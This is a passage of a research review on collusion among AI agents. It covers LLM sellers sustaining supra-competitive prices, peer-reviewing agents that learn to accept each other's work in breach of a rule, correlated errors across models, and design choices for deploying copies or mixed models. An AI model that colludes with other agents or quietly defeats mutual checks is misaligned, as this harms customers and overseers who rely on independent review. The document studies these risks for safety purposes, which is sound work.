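| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
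| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' index was low because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because they competed. Both the sellers and their customers were worse off than under a cartel.

Overall, mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Among markets without GPT, the two-model markets were slightly more collusive than the same-model ones (0.66 versus 0.58). With only 20 runs each, none of the differences for the two-model markets is reliable on its own. The market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average same-model market.

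Lee attributes the pattern to each model's opening price. Gemini sellers always began at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then nearly stopped, even if a rival undercut them. Markets with a Gemini seller started high and tended to settle high, whichever model it was paired with. Sharing an opening price could also hurt copies. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 to the end and earned less than half the competitive profit.

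Collusion between different models survived some undercutting because the higher-priced sellers tolerated it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, which gave DeepSeek noticeably higher profits. Gemini seldom retaliated, so both kept earning well above the competitive level. Two copies of the same model, with the same pricing habits, would more likely have charged the same price and split the profit evenly.

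Other studies also find that mixing models makes little difference by itself. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of firms that each sell two goods and can collude by leaving one good to the other firm. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of copies.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers trade with five buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when they all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With three GPT sellers and two Claude sellers, it was $89.37. That is about a dollar below the weighted average of the other two prices, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate test, letting GPT sellers message each other raised the price from $87.71 to $90.52. This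 $2.81 increase is the same as the gap between all-GPT and all-Claude sellers. Newer models may bargain differently.

### Which differences between sellers matter?

Keppo and colleagues tested two sellers that differed in one way at a time, using open models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
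|---|---|
| Two identical patient sellers | 22% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| One patient, one that cares only about the current round | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a simple trial-and-error learner | 2% to 8% |
| Two that care only about the current round | About 0% |

The two sellers running models of different sizes took more than twice as long as two identical sellers to settle on a price, but the price was almost the same. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Sellers that differed in patience or in what they could see colluded much less, even though they ran on the same weights.

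Keppo and colleagues take these results as evidence that differences between sellers undermine collusion. The patience results fit a simpler explanation just as well, which is that impatient sellers have less reason to collude. Two patient sellers raised the price by 22% and two impatient ones didn't raise it at all. The average of those two markets is 11%, almost exactly what the mixed pair achieved, so the difference between the sellers seems to have had no effect of its own. The same check isn't possible for information, because the researchers ran no market in which neither seller could see the other's prices.

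Prices fell as the number of sellers rose. Three identical sellers charged $2.00 on average, four charged $1.63, and five failed to settle on a price and ended at about $1.51. In the quiz, by contrast, larger groups colluded more, because only one copy had to post a missing answer. Sellers can keep a price high only if all of them hold it, and each additional seller might undercut the others.

Copies may also collude or compete depending on how their owners deploy them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that named a price every period, after seeing the full record of past prices, could keep prices high when they played their own copies. Copies that instead worked from a summary of their own past profits, and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities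 for each price, drove prices down towards cost. Prices also stayed above cost in some markets that combined the two designs, with one seller setting a high price and the other regularly undercutting it.

The evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, as do Keppo and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the idea that collusion needs similar sellers, but also with the idea that any two programs can collude if they can react quickly to each other.

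### Agents that check each other's work

Collusion could also defeat arrangements in which one agent checks another. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents review each other's coding work. A rule allowed them to accept the work only after reading the full record of how it was done, but that record was always too long to send, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. The points they received, however, usually favoured accepting. Fresh agents rejected the work at first, but after some experience of the rewards, pairs began to accept each other's work based on a summary.

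Once a pair was colluding, Cahyono replaced one of the two with a fresh agent. If the rewards had stopped, a fresh copy of the remaining colluder's model never accepted, although the colluder usually still did. The copy had the same weights as the colluder but no memory of earlier rounds, so sharing weights didn't make it collude. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories at that point, collusion ended in every case.

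If the rewards continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five rounds in 77% of the runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model, compared with an average of 79% when it ran on the same model (50%, 87% or 100%, depending on the model). The newcomer's model affected how quickly collusion returned, since DeepSeek's agents learned to accept faster than the others, but a newcomer on a different model was no safer overall.

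## Is it safer to deploy copies or a mix of models?

An owner who needs a hundred agents can run a hundred copies of one model or divide the work among models from several companies. Most choose copies. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations use an existing one, and once they trust a model, they have little reason to start again with another.

Copies are also easier to test. An owner who uses one model has only one kind of pair to test. Five models from five companies make 15 kinds of pair, and a team of five agents chosen from them can have 126 different line-ups. Whenever a company updates its model, the owner has to retest five of the 15 pairs. Copies also share conventions, so they avoid many of the failures that occur between agents built separately. When one copy makes a serious mistake, the owner learns about a weakness in all of them and can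 correct it once.

The drawback of deploying copies is that they all share any flaw in the weights. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as a goal that conflicts with its owner's, and that different models' flaws are independent.

| | Five copies of one model | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is flawed | 5% | 23% |
| Most of the agents are flawed | 5% | 0.1% |
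| All of the agents are flawed | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

On average, 5% of the agents are flawed whether we deploy copies or a mix. Copies are safer if one flawed agent can do the damage alone, for instance by leaking customers' data. The mix is far safer if the damage requires most of the agents to fail or go along with it. A mix also contains sound agents that might notice a flawed one, while a flawed model's copies all have the same flaw.

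The figures in the right-hand column hold only if the models are independent. If companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, the true figures for a mix will be closer to those for copies.

### Diverse agents with separate jobs

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints part of a 2019 report, that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't individually trust. Some systems would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and further systems would carry it out and monitor the results. A deceptive proposal would succeed only if every critic went along with it. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder:

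| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| Part of the group is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similar agents, with shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions, with little visible |
| Agents know that these conditions hold | Agents lack this knowledge |

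The effect of adding agents depends on how many of them must take part for collusion to work. A larger group made collusion easier in Tan and colleagues' quiz, where one copy's note was enough, and harder in Keppo and colleagues' markets, where every seller had to keep its price up.

Only one of the six conditions concerns how alike the agents are, and an owner can meet part of it without changing models by giving copies different histories and goals. In a forum reply, Drexler welcomed the idea that instances of one model could play different roles if given different prompts. His argument therefore supports dividing work carefully at least as much as buying models from several companies.

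Critics of this approach doubt that the conditions would hold for very capable agents. If twenty such agents would all do better by cooperating than by informing on each other, they have a reason to look for a way to cooperate, and they may find one their owner didn't think of. They could persuade each other, inspect each other, or work out how the others are likely to reason, none of which requires shared weights. Programs built on different principles can cooperate after reading each other's code, and Za and colleagues found that language models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the stranger's choice matched theirs.

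Giving two agents opposed goals would remove their motive to collude only if the goals were exact opposites, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other. In most other cases, both agents would prefer some outcome to open conflict, and developers can't yet set models' goals precisely enough to make them exact opposites.

Drexler replied that dismissing the approach "calls for something like a theorem", not general remarks about how clever the agents are. He has a point, because intelligence doesn't give an agent information it has no way to get. Duclaux and colleagues proved that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not stable if the players can change their behaviour undetected. But their theorem covers owners who choose programs to maximise their own payoffs, and agents that reason like evidential decision theorists might cooperate anyway if they believe they think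 alike. The dispute therefore depends partly on how alike models from different companies are.

### How different are different companies' models?

Independent models would make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 open models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

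Models from the same developer were not reliably more likely to make the same mistakes. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points in agreement on errors, so the best models tended to make the same mistakes regardless of who built them. Among the open models, sharing a developer was associated with a larger rise, about 7 points, and accuracy mattered less. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

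Newer studies mostly agree that different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. On a mixture of tests, it was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.46 for models in different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so an owner who checks models two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together.

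Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key marks everyone who is right as wrong in the same way. But the questions don't seem to explain all of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters.

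Different models still make less similar errors than copies do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of rough numerical estimates, found that the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same small model and 0.59 when they came from different models. A standard formula for combining correlated estimates implies that 30 answers from one model contain as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 answers from different models only as much as 1.65. Pairs of models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other pairs.

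Two models may make similar errors on one task but not on another. Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's deviations and Gemini's. Another group of models in that test averaged 0.90 with each other. An owner who wants two models that fail differently has to compare them on the work they will do.

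### Similar answers to open questions

Different models can also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of requests. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82.

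These scores make the answers seem more alike than they are, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that even answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison.

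Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time, even though most such pairs come from different models. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt also reliably increased the variety of answers, so an owner who wants varied ideas can get some of them from one model.

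### Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults

Suppose an owner has two agents check the same work, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

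P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values come from an experiment in which 15 open models judged whether statements were true. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for two models in different families. In this example, a second reviewer from a different family would catch 9 more faults in every 1,000 than one from the same family.

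That gain disappears if the reviewer from a different family is somewhat less accurate. If it misses 15% of faults instead of 10%, the two reviewers together miss 43, one more than the pair from the same family. A reviewer from the same family that misses only 5% would reduce the total to 29. Accuracy therefore matters at least as much as diversity, and the experiment supports this. Both models accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they didn't. A second method of measurement reversed the order, giving 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing the right pair mattered far more than choosing different families. Gorbett and colleagues took these judgements from the models' internal activity, so written reviews might give somewhat different figures.

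A deterministic exact copy adds nothing as a second reviewer, because it misses the same 100 faults. With random sampling, a second copy can catch some of the faults that the first missed. Suppose a model always misses 50 faults and has a 1 in 19 chance of missing each of the other 950. On average, one copy misses 100 faults, and two copies both miss about 53. Adding more copies can reduce the total to 50 but no further, because every copy misses those 50.

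Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of *φ* is

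*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

which comes to 2.2 for this panel and can never exceed 2.6, however many similar judges join. On the same measure, people scored between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the set of questions. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, although nine independent judges of this quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%).

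Voting worked better for computer programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents using 23 models write the same missile-defence program in three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. These shared failures occurred mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Even so, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68% of the groups never failed.

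These results are compatible because Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average program, while Kohli and the law study compared it with the best model. Adding other models may bring little benefit if the owner already knows which one is best for a task, but if not, a mix can reduce the harm from having picked a bad one. Chen also found that when the models were equally good, combining answers from different models beat combining several answers from one.

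Owners often have no answer key for measuring the errors two models share. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find a minimum number of shared errors without one. The owner asks both models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must both have accepted the false one. In the paper's example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because without an answer key, two models that accept only the false statement look the same as two that accept only the true one.

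### When every owner makes the same choice

The model that is best for each owner may be a bad choice for them collectively. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but others may have been rejected because the models made the same mistake.

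Ballestero and colleagues quote a similar warning about financial markets. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI could make markets more fragile if many investors act on the same signal from one base model. A single investor can't prevent this by mixing models, because the danger comes from the models other investors use.

### What an owner can change besides the model

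Testing does not reduce useful cooperation. Pairs are the cheapest to test, but in the quiz experiment their behaviour was a good predictor only for groups of up to 16. Larger groups mostly colluded more than predicted. An owner who plans to run a hundred agents together therefore needs to test about that many together before relying on them.

Agents that will work with unfamiliar partners also need to be tested with them. The test partners should come from a different training method or company, because agents trained by the same method can work together almost perfectly and still fail with all others, as happened in the card game Hanabi.

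Giving copies different roles can improve their work and make collusion harder. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, copies told to divide the work needed only simple labels to do it. In pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, hiding the rival's past prices from one seller reduced collusion far more than switching that seller to a smaller model. But variety for its own sake hurts when agents need to give the same answer, because personas, higher temperatures and mixed models all made them less likely to match.

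Limiting what agents know about each other is a more direct way to reduce collusion, but it also reduces useful cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues recommend treating this information as something the designer controls. In their simulations, cooperation rose as the players learned more about each other, and the same mechanism would help two honest agents trade or two reviewers hide a fault. Withholding the information may be difficult. An owner can leave the other agents' model out of the prompt, but an agent on a very popular model can guess that many of the others run on it too. The information also doesn't always matter. Telling copies that they faced a copy raised collusion among small groups of Gemma agents, but it hardly changed how often models matched in the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues.

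Shared writing spaces involve a similar trade-off. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident organised themselves through a message board, and in the quiz, copies of Gemma were more willing to post answers after reading a page full of other agents' notes. An owner can give agents fewer places to leave messages, or clear those places between tasks. But a team building software needs to know who is doing what, and without a shared record its members may duplicate work. None of these experiments measured how much useful work a team loses without a shared space, so an owner would have to test that too.

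Public conventions, by contrast, shift the balance towards more cooperation. Claude Fable's Hanabi programs, for example, did much better with a convention-following bot once Fable had the same conventions in writing. Such conventions give a mix of models one of the main advantages of copies, and people can read them, unlike habits stored in a model's weights. But they also remove some of a mix's protection against collusion. In the quiz, Qwen and Gemma agents seldom colluded with each other because they favoured different page titles, and a public rule for naming pages would have removed that obstacle.
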